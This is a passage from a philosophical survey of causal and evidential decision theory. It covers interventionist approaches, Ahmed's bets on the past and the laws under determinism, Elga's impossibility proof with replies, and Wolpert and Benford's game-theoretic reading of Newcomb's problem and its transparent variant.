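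Stern considers this average the most natural extension of Meek and Glymour's framework, but he thinks it fails because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. In his example, Moriah is deciding whether to make her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. Among children, an obsession with Halloween leads to both yellowish skin and being ostracised at school. Moriah is sure that her iron levels are not influencing her decision, but she suspects that an obsession might be. She should therefore disregard the correlation with fatigue and give some weight to the one with being ostracised. The average cannot treat them differently in this way, because as soon as she has any doubt that she is intervening, it counts both against the costume.

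In Stern's own theory, the agent evaluates her intention instead of the act itself. She works out how good forming the intention would be under each causal model that might be true, including models in which something else in the graph causes her intention, and weights the results by her confidence in each model. None of the models that Moriah takes seriously connects her iron levels to her intention, so she can leave fatigue out of her decision.

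Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both. Almost all philosophers who discuss the case say that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, and many evidential decision theorists agree. But on Stern's theory, she has a reason to abstain if she suspects that the gene influences her decisions. He accepts this result, and suggests that people find it strange because they assume by default that they are intervening. The theory does better with a case from Andy Egan, in which a button kills all psychopaths and the agent believes that only a psychopath would press it. Most philosophers think she should not press it. If she is confident enough that she is not a psychopath, treating her choice as an intervention implies that she should. On Stern's theory she should not, because she does not believe that she can press it without being a psychopath.

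Stern also denies that an agent must be able to intervene in order to have a decision to make. He thinks it is enough that she does not yet know what she will do and believes she will do whatever she decides. This is close to Hieronymi's view, although Hieronymi's walker can decide even when she already knows the result.

### Real choices that are not interventions

Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that the technical vocabulary makes the premise look more innocent than it is. In a causal model, an agent can "intervene" on her act only if the act has some cause that is independent of the other causes in the graph. A person can face a genuine choice without such a cause, even though it sounds obvious that anyone with a genuine choice can intervene on her act.

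The worked example above is such a case. The predictor is fallible only because he sometimes misreads character, while character fully determines the act. One can still delete the term for the act and do the arithmetic, but the result doesn't correspond to anything that could happen in the model. Schwarz concedes that this agent lacks libertarian freedom, which is incompatible with having one's choices determined by earlier causes, but he does not think this matters. Philosophers disagree about whether libertarian freedom is coherent, and almost nobody thinks that robots have it. Yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory because they want to program artificial agents.

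Even if a model contains an outside cause, it may be the wrong one. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box against her character. They are independent of her character, so they qualify as interventions, but she does not control them and they do not depend on what she believes or wants. If she evaluated one-boxing by supposing such an intervention, she would be evaluating how good it would be for her muscles to twitch.

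A defender of interventions could answer that the outside cause can have causes of its own, as long as it is independent of whatever the predictor examined, and that this afternoon's deliberation might be independent of yesterday's brain scan. That is possible for some predictors, but if a scan regularly reveals how people's deliberations will end, its success is evidence against independence. Schwarz makes the same point in a later post, saying that the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she actually decides.

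She could also imagine an intervention further back, on her decision theory. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) includes an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast, so the predictor could adapt if someone outside the model replaced her theory. Without that arrow he could not, and his forecast might become inaccurate. The paper finds that the size of this effect is crucial when comparing decision theories. In FDT, the intervention is instead on the output of the decision function.

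### What remains of causal decision theory

Combining interventions with EDT's rule raises another problem, which would arise even if every choice were an intervention. The causal Markov condition restricts objective chances, but an agent may not know those chances. Stern illustrates this with two meteorologists. Jim puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and Kim puts both at 0.4. One of them is right about both. Someone who trusts them equally starts out 60% confident of bad air. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, she should become two-thirds confident that Jim is right, and therefore about 67% confident of bad air in Shanghai, even though she knows that neither city's weather affects the other's.

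In Schwarz's parallel case for choices, an agent is certain that her intervention and some outcome are causally unconnected. She thinks it equally likely that both have a chance of 0.9 and that both have a chance of 0.1. Her probability for the outcome is 0.5, but supposing that she intervenes raises it to 0.82. Under EDT's rule, she would act on this correlation, so supposing interventions is not enough to turn EDT's rule into CDT.

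In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern (2017) avoids the problem by adapting David Lewis's version of CDT. The agent evaluates each act under every causal hypothesis, then averages the results, weighting each by her confidence in that hypothesis before supposing the act. In Schwarz's example, the probability of the outcome is 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, whatever she does, and the average is 0.5 for either act.

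Schwarz responded that this change makes the interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as separate hypotheses. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each, even if she supposes an ordinary act rather than an intervention. The remaining theory is more or less the one Lewis and Brian Skyrms had published by 1982, and it applies to robots as well as people.

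A conversation with Stern led Schwarz to withdraw part of this. *IDT again* explains that if a hypothesis makes it certain that the box is full, the arrow from the forecast to the contents is superfluous, and a standard axiom excludes superfluous arrows. One could keep the arrow by adopting unusual conditional probabilities, but these would already include the causal assumptions. An orthodox model has to cover both a full box and an empty one with a single hypothesis, and then the act is evidence about the contents again. Schwarz became more doubtful that causal models are much help in decision theory.

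Stern has since tried to rescue Meek and Glymour's original idea by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. One possible requirement, chance transparency, is that the agent is certain of the chance that she will choose each option. This solves the problem of unknown chances, because her choice no longer gives her evidence about them. It does not help the pregnant woman, who may already know all the chances. For her, Stern proposes chance indifference, the stronger requirement that every option has the same chance. He uses it to justify a different response to the oracle's news, in which the woman supposes that something from outside made the baby underweight, so that her smoking offers no competing explanation.

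Chance indifference is a far stronger assumption than claim (a), that each act on the list is within the agent's power. Under this assumption, someone whose upbringing makes her 90% likely to keep a promise would not be making a genuine choice when she keeps it. Stern accepts that many people will find such requirements too demanding, and he is content for them to treat his results as the start of an argument against CDT.

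Causal decision theorists can avoid these requirements by returning to counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* argues that the classic versions of CDT were always about counterfactuals, and that even Skyrms, whose version did not mention them, accepted a reformulation that did. This approach does not require the agent's act to have a cause outside the graph, but a two-boxer still has to defend claim (c).

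## When the past and the laws of nature settle the act

Counterfactual versions of CDT face a problem if determinism is true. An agent who follows them compares acts while holding fixed everything she cannot causally affect, including the remote past and the laws of nature. Under determinism, she can hold both fixed for only one of the acts, because no possible world combines the actual past and laws with any other act. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces the problem to the fact that the agent controls whether she raises her arm, even though the past and the laws, which she does not control, together entail whether she does.

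So if she had acted otherwise, something she cannot affect would have been different. On David Lewis's non-backtracking account, which most causal decision theorists use, the laws would have been different. A small "miracle", an event that breaks the actual laws, would have occurred shortly before the act and let the other act happen. On the philosopher Cian Dorr's account, which he prefers because it keeps the laws the same, the past would have been different all the way back, but only in microscopic detail. Who is right makes no difference to most decisions, because people rarely care about the exact laws of physics or where particles were long ago. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed constructed a decision in which the agent does care.

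### A bet on the past and a bet on the laws

Let D be a deterministic theory of physics for which the agent has overwhelming evidence. Let H be the proposition that the world was, at some moment in the distant past, in a state that leads, given D, to her raising her hand now. H is entirely about the past and does not imply that D is true. She must accept one of two bets on H, and she does so by raising her hand or keeping it down. The payoffs are those that McNamara uses in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*:

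| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Keep it down | wins $10 | loses $1 |

Nothing she does now can affect the distant past, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability *p* for H with both acts:

- Raise her hand: *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10 = $11*p* − $10
- Keep it down: *p* × $10 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $11*p* − $1

Keeping her hand down comes out $9 ahead whatever *p* is, just as two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. But if D is true, two of the four cells describe impossible outcomes. H is then true if she raises her hand, so she wins $1, and false if she keeps it down, so she loses $1. An agent who is certain of D therefore knows that CDT ranks a bet that will lose above one that would win. Ahmed concludes that the case refutes CDT. Kment agrees with him that she should raise her hand, and compares keeping it down to betting that one is not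 taking that very bet.

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021), leans the other way, though he has no strong intuition about the case. It looks to him like Newcomb's problem, with H as a prediction that she will raise her hand. H would be good news, but she has no control over whether it is true, and she does better by keeping her hand down whether it is or not. He also suspects that some descriptions of the bet mislead people. If the bet is on whether the past *causes* her to raise her hand, she can arguably make that false by keeping it down. And if a bookmaker decides who has won by watching her hand, the payoff depends on her act instead of on H, and even CDT tells her to raise it. The case tests CDT only if the payoff depends on the ancient state of the world.

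Ahmed's companion case, about the laws, is harder for a causal decision theorist to accept. The agent now affirms D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she wins $1 if what she signals is true:

| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $1 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $0 | $1 |

She is almost certain of D and cannot affect the laws, so it seems obvious that she should raise her hand. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, CDT implies otherwise. Suppose that D is true and she raises her hand, winning $1. If she had kept it down, the past would have been the same and a miracle would have made D false, so she would still have won. Now suppose that D is true and she keeps her hand down, winning nothing. If she had raised it, D would again have been false, and she would still have won nothing.

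Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to D being true and her hand going up, 0.4 to D being true and her hand staying down, and 0.1 to D being false whatever she does. Her probability that she would win by raising her hand is 0.5, and her probability that she would win by keeping it down is 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6. Under CDT she should therefore keep it down, which means betting against a theory she is 90% confident is true. Schwarz imagines her telling a colleague that she believes the theory, but that since she has denied it, it would have been false if she had affirmed it. He thinks this would hardly satisfy the colleague, and here he sides with Ahmed.

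Dorr's account of counterfactuals, which holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, gives the answers Ahmed wants in both cases, but it raises a similar problem about the past. Schwarz supposes that the agent has independent evidence for H, perhaps because God told her, and can affirm or deny H with her hand. If H is true and she affirms it, then on Dorr's account H would have been false had she denied it, so a denial would also have been true. CDT again favours denying what she has excellent reason to believe.

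He then gives her strong evidence for both D and H, and lets her affirm their conjunction by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. D and H together entail that she raises it. If she supposes that she keeps it down, the conjunction must be false and her denial true. If she supposes that she raises it, her affirmation is only very likely to be true. On this reasoning she should deny the conjunction, and so should a follower of EDT, who also evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it. Bets of this kind are therefore a problem for EDT as well as CDT.

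### Why one way of supposing cannot give both answers

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that a better account of counterfactuals will not solve the problem. His proof covers every theory that values an act by its average payoff, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs it. In EDT, supposing an act is like learning that one will perform it, while in most versions of CDT it means considering what would happen if one did. The proof requires only that supposing an act gives it a probability of one and that the resulting probabilities obey the usual rules.

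Elga considers two verdicts that a causal decision theorist would like to combine:

- *Bet*: in the bet on the laws, the agent should raise her hand if she is more than 50% confident of D.
- *Two-box*: in a Newcomb problem about the past, she should keep her hand down. She receives a large prize *M* if H is true, and a small prize *T* if she keeps her hand down.

She has the same probabilities in both problems, and only the prizes differ. The letters below stand for her probabilities on each supposition, and each row adds up to one.

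| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros reflect the definition of H. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true and H is false, she keeps it down. The proof has four steps:

1. In the bet on the laws, raising her hand wins if D is true, which has probability *a*. Keeping it down wins if D is false, which has probability *d* + *f*. *Bet* therefore requires *d* + *f* < *a*.
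2. In the Newcomb problem, raising her hand is worth *M*(*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth *Md* + *T*. *Two-box* therefore requires *a* + *b* − *d* < *T*/*M*.
3. *Two-box* is supposed to hold however small *T* is compared with *M*. So *a* + *b* − *d* cannot be greater than zero, which means that *a* ≤ *d* − *b*.
4. Together, these give *d* + *f* < *d* − *b*, and so *f* + *b* < 0. But probabilities cannot be negative.

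The conflict is over *d*, the probability that H is true and the laws in D fail, supposing that she keeps her hand down. To justify two-boxing, *d* must be large enough that keeping her hand down makes H no less likely, but to justify betting on the laws, it must be smaller than *a*.

A shorter result bears more directly on the free-choice premise. Assume that her probabilities for H and for D each stay the same whichever act she supposes. Then *d* = *a* + *b*, and *e* = *a*. Since *d*, *e* and *f* add up to one, 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1, so *a* is at most one half. Under this assumption, *a* is also her probability for D. Anyone who is more than 50% confident of D must therefore let her opinion of either the past or the laws vary with the act she supposes.

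Elga thinks one could reasonably give up *Bet*, *Two-box*, or the assumption that we evaluate acts by supposing that they are performed, but he is reluctant to choose among them. Someone who thinks that laws merely summarise what happens could reject *Bet* on the grounds that her act helps determine what the laws are. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which does not evaluate acts by supposing that they are performed, allows both *Bet* and *Two-box* but faces counterexamples.

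### Probabilities that move with the prizes

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but thinks CDT can still be defended. The proof assumes the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco thinks the agent's probabilities change during deliberation, and that different prizes can move them in different directions. An agent who believes D can regard the laws as a predictor. As she becomes more confident that she will raise her hand, she becomes more confident that H is true.

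Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She is initially 75% confident that he expected her to stay, so the causal expected value is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going. The difference grows as she leans towards staying. In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is $5 better whatever she believes. She ends up confident that she will stay in the first problem and go in the second, although she starts both with the same beliefs. Elga's proof shows that a single set of probabilities cannot support both of his verdicts, but an agent may have different probabilities in the two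 problems by the time she acts.

One could try to block this reply by offering both of Elga's bets at once, so that a single movement of the hand settles both. Fusco answers that combining the prizes creates a new decision problem. Suppose the law bet pays $2,000 and the agent earns $1,000 by keeping her hand down. Keeping it down is no longer better in every state, because if D is true she gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000. A causal decision theorist can then let her raise her hand without abandoning two-boxing. If the law bet pays only $100, keeping her hand down is still better in every state, so she should keep it down.

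Fusco's version of CDT permits any act that looks at least as good as the alternatives once the agent is confident of performing it. In the first Hoboken problem, both staying and going pass this test, so the agent gets no definite advice. The theory also relies on the agent having probabilities for her own present acts, an assumption Spohn and Levi reject. The agent must also be able to raise her confidence in either act at will, even if D rules one of them out. Fusco grants that without this ability there would be reason to doubt that the agent faces a decision.

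The reply also doesn't seem to help with Elga's shorter result, which applies to whatever probabilities the agent has when she acts, as long as she is still more than 50% confident of D. Fusco does not say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and thinks practical advice need not depend on the answer. That may be true of a trip to Secaucus, but in the bet on the laws, the value of keeping the agent's hand down depends on whether D would still have been true.

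### Holding different facts fixed in different problems

Elga also raises the possibility that an agent should suppose acts in different ways in different problems. McNamara develops a theory of this kind from the observation that counterfactuals depend on context. He borrows an example from Dorr about Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true, deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. This sounds absurd, because people discussing Frank's career take the law for granted when they imagine the glass of water.

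On McNamara's theory, the agent holds fixed the answers to the questions that matter in her decision, provided that her acts do not causally affect them. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether D is true, so she holds D fixed and raises her hand. In Newcomb's problem, she holds the contents of the box fixed and takes both boxes. In the bet on the past, H and D both matter, but she cannot hold both fixed while varying her act, so McNamara has her hold neither fixed. Her calculation then agrees with EDT's, and she raises her hand.

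This gives the intuitive answer in all three cases, but it abandons Elga's *Two-box* verdict about the past. It also needs a general rule for deciding which questions matter, and Elga warns that one may be hard to find, especially for decisions that combine features of his two problems.

In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) proposes that if the agent had chosen otherwise, the laws and the initial conditions of the universe would still have been the same. A simple way to get this result is to allow impossible worlds, in which the actual past and laws hold but the agent does something they rule out. Schwarz asks how an agent could assign a value to a self-contradictory outcome.

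### A weighted average of EDT and CDT

Kment changes the rule for evaluating acts so that an agent assesses each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the "unaffected" facts, meaning those that are not causally downstream of her decision. These normally include the past and the laws of nature. He regards it as wishful thinking to evaluate an act by imagining that something she knows to be an unaffected fact is false.

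If those facts settle what she does, only the act she actually performs is compatible with them. Assuming that one-boxing is compatible with them then amounts to assuming that she takes one box, so she should evaluate it as EDT does. If the facts leave both acts open, the assumption gives her no new information, and she should use CDT. An agent who is unsure whether they settle her act combines the two results:

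Value of an act = *w* × (its value under EDT if the facts settle what she does) + (1 − *w*) × (its value under CDT if they do not)

Here *w* is her probability that the unaffected facts settle what she does, given that they are compatible with the act she is evaluating. If she is certain that these facts settle her act, then in the bet on the past, raising her hand is worth $1 and keeping it down is worth −$1. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box if she is certain of this, and both boxes if she is certain that her act is open.

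If she is unsure and *w* is the same for both acts, the arithmetic is the same as for an agent who is unsure whether she is intervening, and one-boxing is better whenever *w* is above about 0.001. An agent who thinks it 1% likely that the past and the laws settle her act, and has no idea which act that would be, has a *w* of about 0.005, so she should take one box. Kment's rule preserves two-boxing in principle, but with the usual payoffs it would require many causal decision theorists to take one box.

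Its advice also changes abruptly. Suppose the agent believes that the past and the laws make one of her acts 99% likely, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. Two-boxing is $1,000 better as long as she is certain that they don't settle the act, but one-boxing is $979,000 better once she is certain that they do. Kment replies that her probability for the million, given that an act is compatible with the unaffected facts, jumps at the same point. That explains how the jump in advice arises, but someone who finds the jump implausible may take the explanation as an objection to conditioning on compatibility at all.

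Kment accepts a surprising result about the laws as well. A random device has chosen which of three statements is true:

- D is true and the past determines that the agent will deny it (60%).
- D is true and the past determines that she will affirm it (10%).
- D is false and the laws leave her act open (30%).

She is 70% confident of D. To evaluate affirming it, she sets aside the first possibility, which is incompatible with affirming it. The probabilities of the other two are in the ratio one to three, so her affirmation has a one-in-four chance of being true. To evaluate denying it, she sets aside the second possibility, and her denial has a one-in-three chance of being true. She should therefore deny a theory that she thinks is probably correct. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but a similar result made Ahmed's case about the laws look like a counterexample to CDT.

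### Whether a determinist can deliberate

In a blog post, Pruss argues that CDT needs agents who disbelieve determinism. He imagines Fred, who wants what is best for the agent and knows everything except what she will choose and what her choice will cause. Ideally, she would make the choice Fred would be most pleased to hear about. She doesn't know everything Fred knows, so she has to estimate how good each act would look to him.

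If determinism is true, Fred's knowledge already entails what the agent will do. The expected value he would assign to the other act is conditional on something impossible, so it is undefined. The agent therefore cannot compare the values of the two acts. Even if she only thinks determinism might be true, she must allow for possibilities in which one of the values is undefined. Pruss infers that in a deterministic world, only people who were wrong about the basic structure of reality could choose rationally. He concludes that if people can choose rationally without such an error, determinism is false.

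Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also treats the possibility of predetermined choices as a challenge for CDT. Solomon has identified three ways to deal with the undefined values, all with drawbacks. The agent could assume that nothing has predetermined her choice, whatever her evidence suggests. She could leave the impossible combinations of act and state out of her calculation, but then the usual reasoning no longer supports two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Or she could count impossible outcomes, but then she would make the bad bets in Ahmed's cases. Sandgren and Williamson tried to avoid these drawbacks by excluding outcomes that the agent is certain would break the laws of nature. Solomon doubts that their theory preserves two-boxing in every case.

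James Joyce favours something like the first solution. He argues that if D is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible and she is not really choosing, so she should consider only what would happen if D is false. Kment objects with an example in which an agent bets on whether determinism is true. If she bets on determinism, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should bet against determinism even if she is nearly certain of it, because she should ignore the case in which it is true and she loses $1,000,000.

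Pruss's argument depends on the questionable assumption that Fred is the ideal adviser. An adviser who can deduce what the agent will do has nothing left to advise her about. A friend who had looked inside the opaque box but did not know the state of every particle could still compare one-boxing with two-boxing. Pruss could fairly ask why a better-informed adviser should be less useful. A causal decision theorist who prefers the friend must explain which facts the adviser should know, which is much the same task as explaining which facts to hold fixed.

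### What determinism rules out

Elga's shorter result refutes a much stronger version of claim (c), that everything beyond the agent's causal control would have been the same whichever act she performed. Claim (c) itself concerns only the forecast. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the forecast and the money in the box are visible, large-scale facts. Lewis can keep them fixed by supposing a miracle shortly before the act, and Dorr can often do so by supposing a past that differs only in the positions of particles. Determinism therefore does not show that the box would have been empty had a one-boxer taken both. But a two-boxer cannot defend claim (c) merely by saying that the agent has no influence over the past. She has no influence over the laws either, and under determinism the past and the laws cannot both be held fixed when supposing a different act.

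Determinism refutes claim (a), that each act is within the agent's power, only if an agent's power to act depends on what is possible given the actual past and laws. Incompatibilists, who think that determinism excludes freedom, generally hold that it does. McNamara rejects their conclusion, and Kment is neutral. Ahmed's cases cannot settle whether determinism refutes (a), because they depend on the agent having a choice. Schwarz makes this explicit by stipulating that the agent thinks questions about what she should do are meaningful in a deterministic world. If she could not have raised her hand, it would hardly be a flaw in CDT that it failed to recommend raising it.

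## What an accurate predictor leaves the agent free to do

If determinism is true, the agent's act is settled even if nobody can work out what it will be. Newcomb's problem adds a predictor whose forecast usually matches the act. Wolpert and Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that this match limits what the agent can be free to do, and that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they assume different kinds of freedom. Newcomb, who worked with Benford and often discussed the problem with him, said he would take just the one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

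### Two games with the same boxes

Let *y* be the act and *g* the forecast. There are two ways to calculate the probability of any combination of the two:

- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)
- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

Both equations hold for any two variables, so they cannot conflict by themselves. Wolpert and Benford turn each equation into a game by letting the agent set one of its two factors and the predictor set the other. A move in these games is a probability, such as a 3/4 chance of taking both boxes, rather than an act.

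An agent they call Fearful reasons from the first equation. She thinks that the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), which is how reliably he foresees each act, and that she sets P(*y*), which is how likely she is to perform each act. Suppose he is perfectly accurate and she takes one box with probability *p*. He then foresees one-boxing with probability *p* as well, and her expected payoff is:

*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

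This is highest when *p* is one, so Fearful takes one box.

Realist reasons from the second equation. She thinks that the predictor sets P(*g*) and she sets P(*y* | *g*). Since she cannot see the forecast, she has to give each act the same probability whatever he forecast. As in CDT's calculation, taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, however likely each forecast was, so she takes both.

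| | Fearful's game | Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor sets | How likely each forecast is, given the act | How likely each forecast is |
| The agent sets | How likely each act is | How likely each act is, whatever the forecast |
| Best choice | One box | Both boxes |

Realist and Fearful each maximise their expected payoff in the game they think they are playing. Wolpert and Benford therefore see no conflict between expected utility and dominance. Dominance reasoning is correct in Realist's game but fails in Fearful's, where the forecast varies with the act.

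Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose an agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4, whatever the predictor forecasts. The predictor does best by forecasting two-boxing every time, but he is then right only 75% of the time, because she takes one box on the other occasions. An agent with Realist's freedom can therefore limit the predictor's accuracy, which Fearful assumed was up to the predictor.

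The same conflict arises with a fallible predictor. Suppose he is right with probability *α* whichever act she performs. The probability that he forecast two-boxing is then *α* if she takes both boxes and 1 − *α* if she takes one. If her act is independent of the forecast, these probabilities must be equal, so *α* is one half. Such a predictor therefore cannot do better than a coin toss if she sometimes takes one box and sometimes both, independently of the forecast. For this reason Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction "a red herring", and repeat the point in the journal version, *The lesson of Newcomb’s paradox* (2013).

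This proof does not apply to an agent who is certain to perform one particular act, but she lacks some of Realist's freedom. If she always takes both boxes, a perfect predictor has to forecast two-boxing, so P(*g*) can no longer be set freely. Fearful's answer still depends on the predictor, because even she does better by taking both boxes when its accuracy is below the 50.05% that readers of *Scientific American* calculated.

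Neither equation includes time, so Wolpert and Benford say their analysis would be the same if the predictor made his "prediction" after the choice, perhaps by watching it. Realist would then resemble someone who assumes she can hide her choice completely from the person watching. This makes her assumption look much bolder, but a causal decision theorist would object that moving the prediction changes the problem. If the predictor fills the box after watching her, taking one box causes the million to be there, so CDT recommends taking one box. The equations leave out the direction of causation, and two-boxers think the answer depends on it.

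### Which game the agent is in

Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until someone specifies the game, and that it then has a single correct answer. They do not say which game is the right one. Their conclusion may explain why sensible people disagree, but it does not help an agent decide which boxes to take.

Their proof shows that Realist's freedom is incompatible with an accurate predictor, such as the predictor in the story. It does not follow that the agent must be playing Fearful's game, because a causal decision theorist need not agree with Realist. Nozick's two-boxer accepts that acts and forecasts are correlated, and so expects to leave with only $1,000. She needs claim (c), that on this occasion the forecast would have been the same had she acted otherwise. Suppose she is certain to take both boxes and the predictor is certain to foresee it.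 These probabilities do not determine what would have been in the box had she taken only one. The proof is more awkward for someone who treats every choice as an intervention, since she does assume that her act is independent of the forecast.

The case of an agent who tosses a coin shows what else Realist has to assume. The blog post *How to formalize predictors* lists three things a predictor might learn about such an agent:

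- He learns her odds of taking one box or two.
- He gets a random forecast, drawn with the same odds as her choice.
- He gets a forecast that is guaranteed to match what she does.

The post rejects the first option partly because it can leave the agent with no best choice. If the predictor fills the box unless she is certain to take both, she should make her chance of one-boxing as small as possible without making it zero, and there is no smallest such chance. It rejects the third because the predictor would have to foresee every source of randomness she might use. (Nozick's 1969 essay avoided the difficulty by having the predictor leave the box empty if he expected her to randomise.)

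Under the remaining option, an agent who takes both boxes with probability 3/4 faces a predictor who forecasts two-boxing with the same probability and is right 62.5% of the time. Once she has set her odds, her act and his forecast are independent, as Realist says. But if she takes one box with probability *p*, her expected payoff is the same as in Fearful's game, and she should take one box for certain. Realist must therefore also assume that the predictor's odds would stay the same if the agent changed hers.

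Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that an agent in Newcomb's problem should not assume this. They agree that she should take both boxes if the predictor is merely lucky. But if his success is not luck, something about her must reveal what she will choose. A rational decision has to fit with a person's other beliefs and desires, so the psychology the predictor examined also produces her choice. On their view, if a one-boxer who won the million had taken both boxes, she would not have received $1,001,000.

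They compare the choice to a golf swing. Golfers need a good follow-through, although the ball has left the club before it begins. In their example, a golfer with an injured shoulder decides to stop swinging as soon as she has hit the ball. She reasons that if she has hit it well, stopping does no harm, and if she has hit it badly, following through will not help. She plays one bad shot after another, because a golfer who is going to stop at that point swings differently from the start.

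The comparison is a good argument for planning the whole swing in advance, but it is less persuasive once the ball is in the air. A golfer who could stop then, without having swung any differently up to that point, would spare her shoulder and lose nothing. Two-boxers believe the agent in front of the boxes is in the same position. Viger and colleagues reply, in effect, that a rational person's final choice cannot depart from her earlier psychology in this way. They accept that this is inconsistent with some libertarian accounts of free will, on which a decision is completely independent of earlier events, but they do not think it takes away her autonomy.

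### Whether reliable prediction removes the choice

A more radical response is that an agent facing such a predictor would have no free choice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls people who respond to Newcomb's problem this way "Wittgensteins", as distinct from one-boxers and two-boxers.

This view needs refinement, because people predict one another all the time. If a man correctly predicts that his wife will lock the front door tonight, that does not show she locks it unfreely, since she is not trying to surprise him. But suppose he bets her a fortune that he can predict which hand she will lock it with every night for a month, and he does far better than chance despite her best efforts. One could conclude that she does not freely choose which hand to use. More generally, a person would lack freedom over an act if someone could predict it better than chance however hard she tried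 to prevent this.

If Newcomb's predictor has this power, it seems as confused to ask what the agent should choose as to ask what a finished electronic circuit should output. A free agent could fool the predictor and should take both boxes. An agent who is not free, and has not bound herself in advance, can only hope that she turns out to be a one-boxer.

Compatibilists, who think that freedom and determinism can both exist, reply that this gets the relation between the predictor and the agent backwards. The predictor is right because he has worked out where her reasoning will lead. If it were going to lead somewhere else, an accurate forecast would be different. Her decision procedure determines the forecast, much as the rules of arithmetic determine what a working calculator shows. She also doesn't know the result before she reaches it. If someone copied her mind onto a computer, the program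 would still have to weigh the two options to reach an answer, even if that answer was inevitable from the start.

Someone who thinks that prediction excludes freedom can object that this changes the subject. Decision theory is meant to advise an agent who can do any of several acts at a particular time. If she could not have done anything else, it is pointless to tell her what she should have done, however complicated the process that produced her act. Compatibilists accept that advice requires alternatives but deny that an alternative must be possible given the exact state of her brain. The two sides therefore disagree about claim (a), that each act on the list is within her power, and the predictor's accuracy does little to resolve that disagreement.

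The test of freedom also seems to measure the wrong ability. The woman who loses the bet is bad at being unpredictable, but on any given night she can lock the door with either hand. Similarly, a player who loses 60% of his games of rock, paper, scissors to a computer can still play paper. Newcomb's predictor may not have shown that he can predict people who are trying to be unpredictable. He pays well for predictable one-boxing, so most of the people he has met had little reason to hide their intentions. His record with them is like the husband's correct prediction that his wife would lock the door.

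An agent who is unsure whether she is free might still decide to take both boxes, reasoning that her choice matters only if she is free. Joyce gives similar advice about determinism. Kment objects that following such advice can lead an agent to take a ruinous bet, and his objection applies to the two-boxer's reasoning as well as to Joyce's advice.

In *against newcomb*, Coelho (2025) denies that anything in the world resembles Newcomb's problem. This is plausible if the predictor never errs, but harder to believe if he is right 60% of the time. That accuracy is enough for Fearful to take one box and for Wolpert and Benford's proof to apply.

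### Letting the agent see the forecast

In the ordinary problem, the agent's act cannot depend on the forecast because the opaque box hides it. If both boxes are transparent, she can look before choosing, so she has four possible policies. Suppose the predictor never errs and puts the million in the box if and only if he predicts she will take that box alone. An outcome is consistent if her act matches the forecast the box reveals.

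| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | Takes one, as forecast | Takes one, against the forecast | One: $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever she sees | Takes both, against the forecast | Takes both, as forecast | One: $1,000 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | Takes one, as forecast | Takes both, as forecast | Two: $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
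| Take both if full, one if empty | Takes both, against the forecast | Takes one, against the forecast | None |

An agent who takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty makes either forecast true, so the predictor's rule does not determine what he does. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that no predictor can follow this rule for every possible agent, since an agent who does the opposite makes either forecast false.

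The usual solution is to change the rule so that the predictor fills the box if and only if he expects the agent to take only that box *if she sees that it is full*. Agents with the first and third policies in the table then find the million, while the other two find an empty box. The defiant agent takes only the empty box and gets nothing. This doesn't prove the predictor wrong, because he made no forecast about how she would respond to an empty box.

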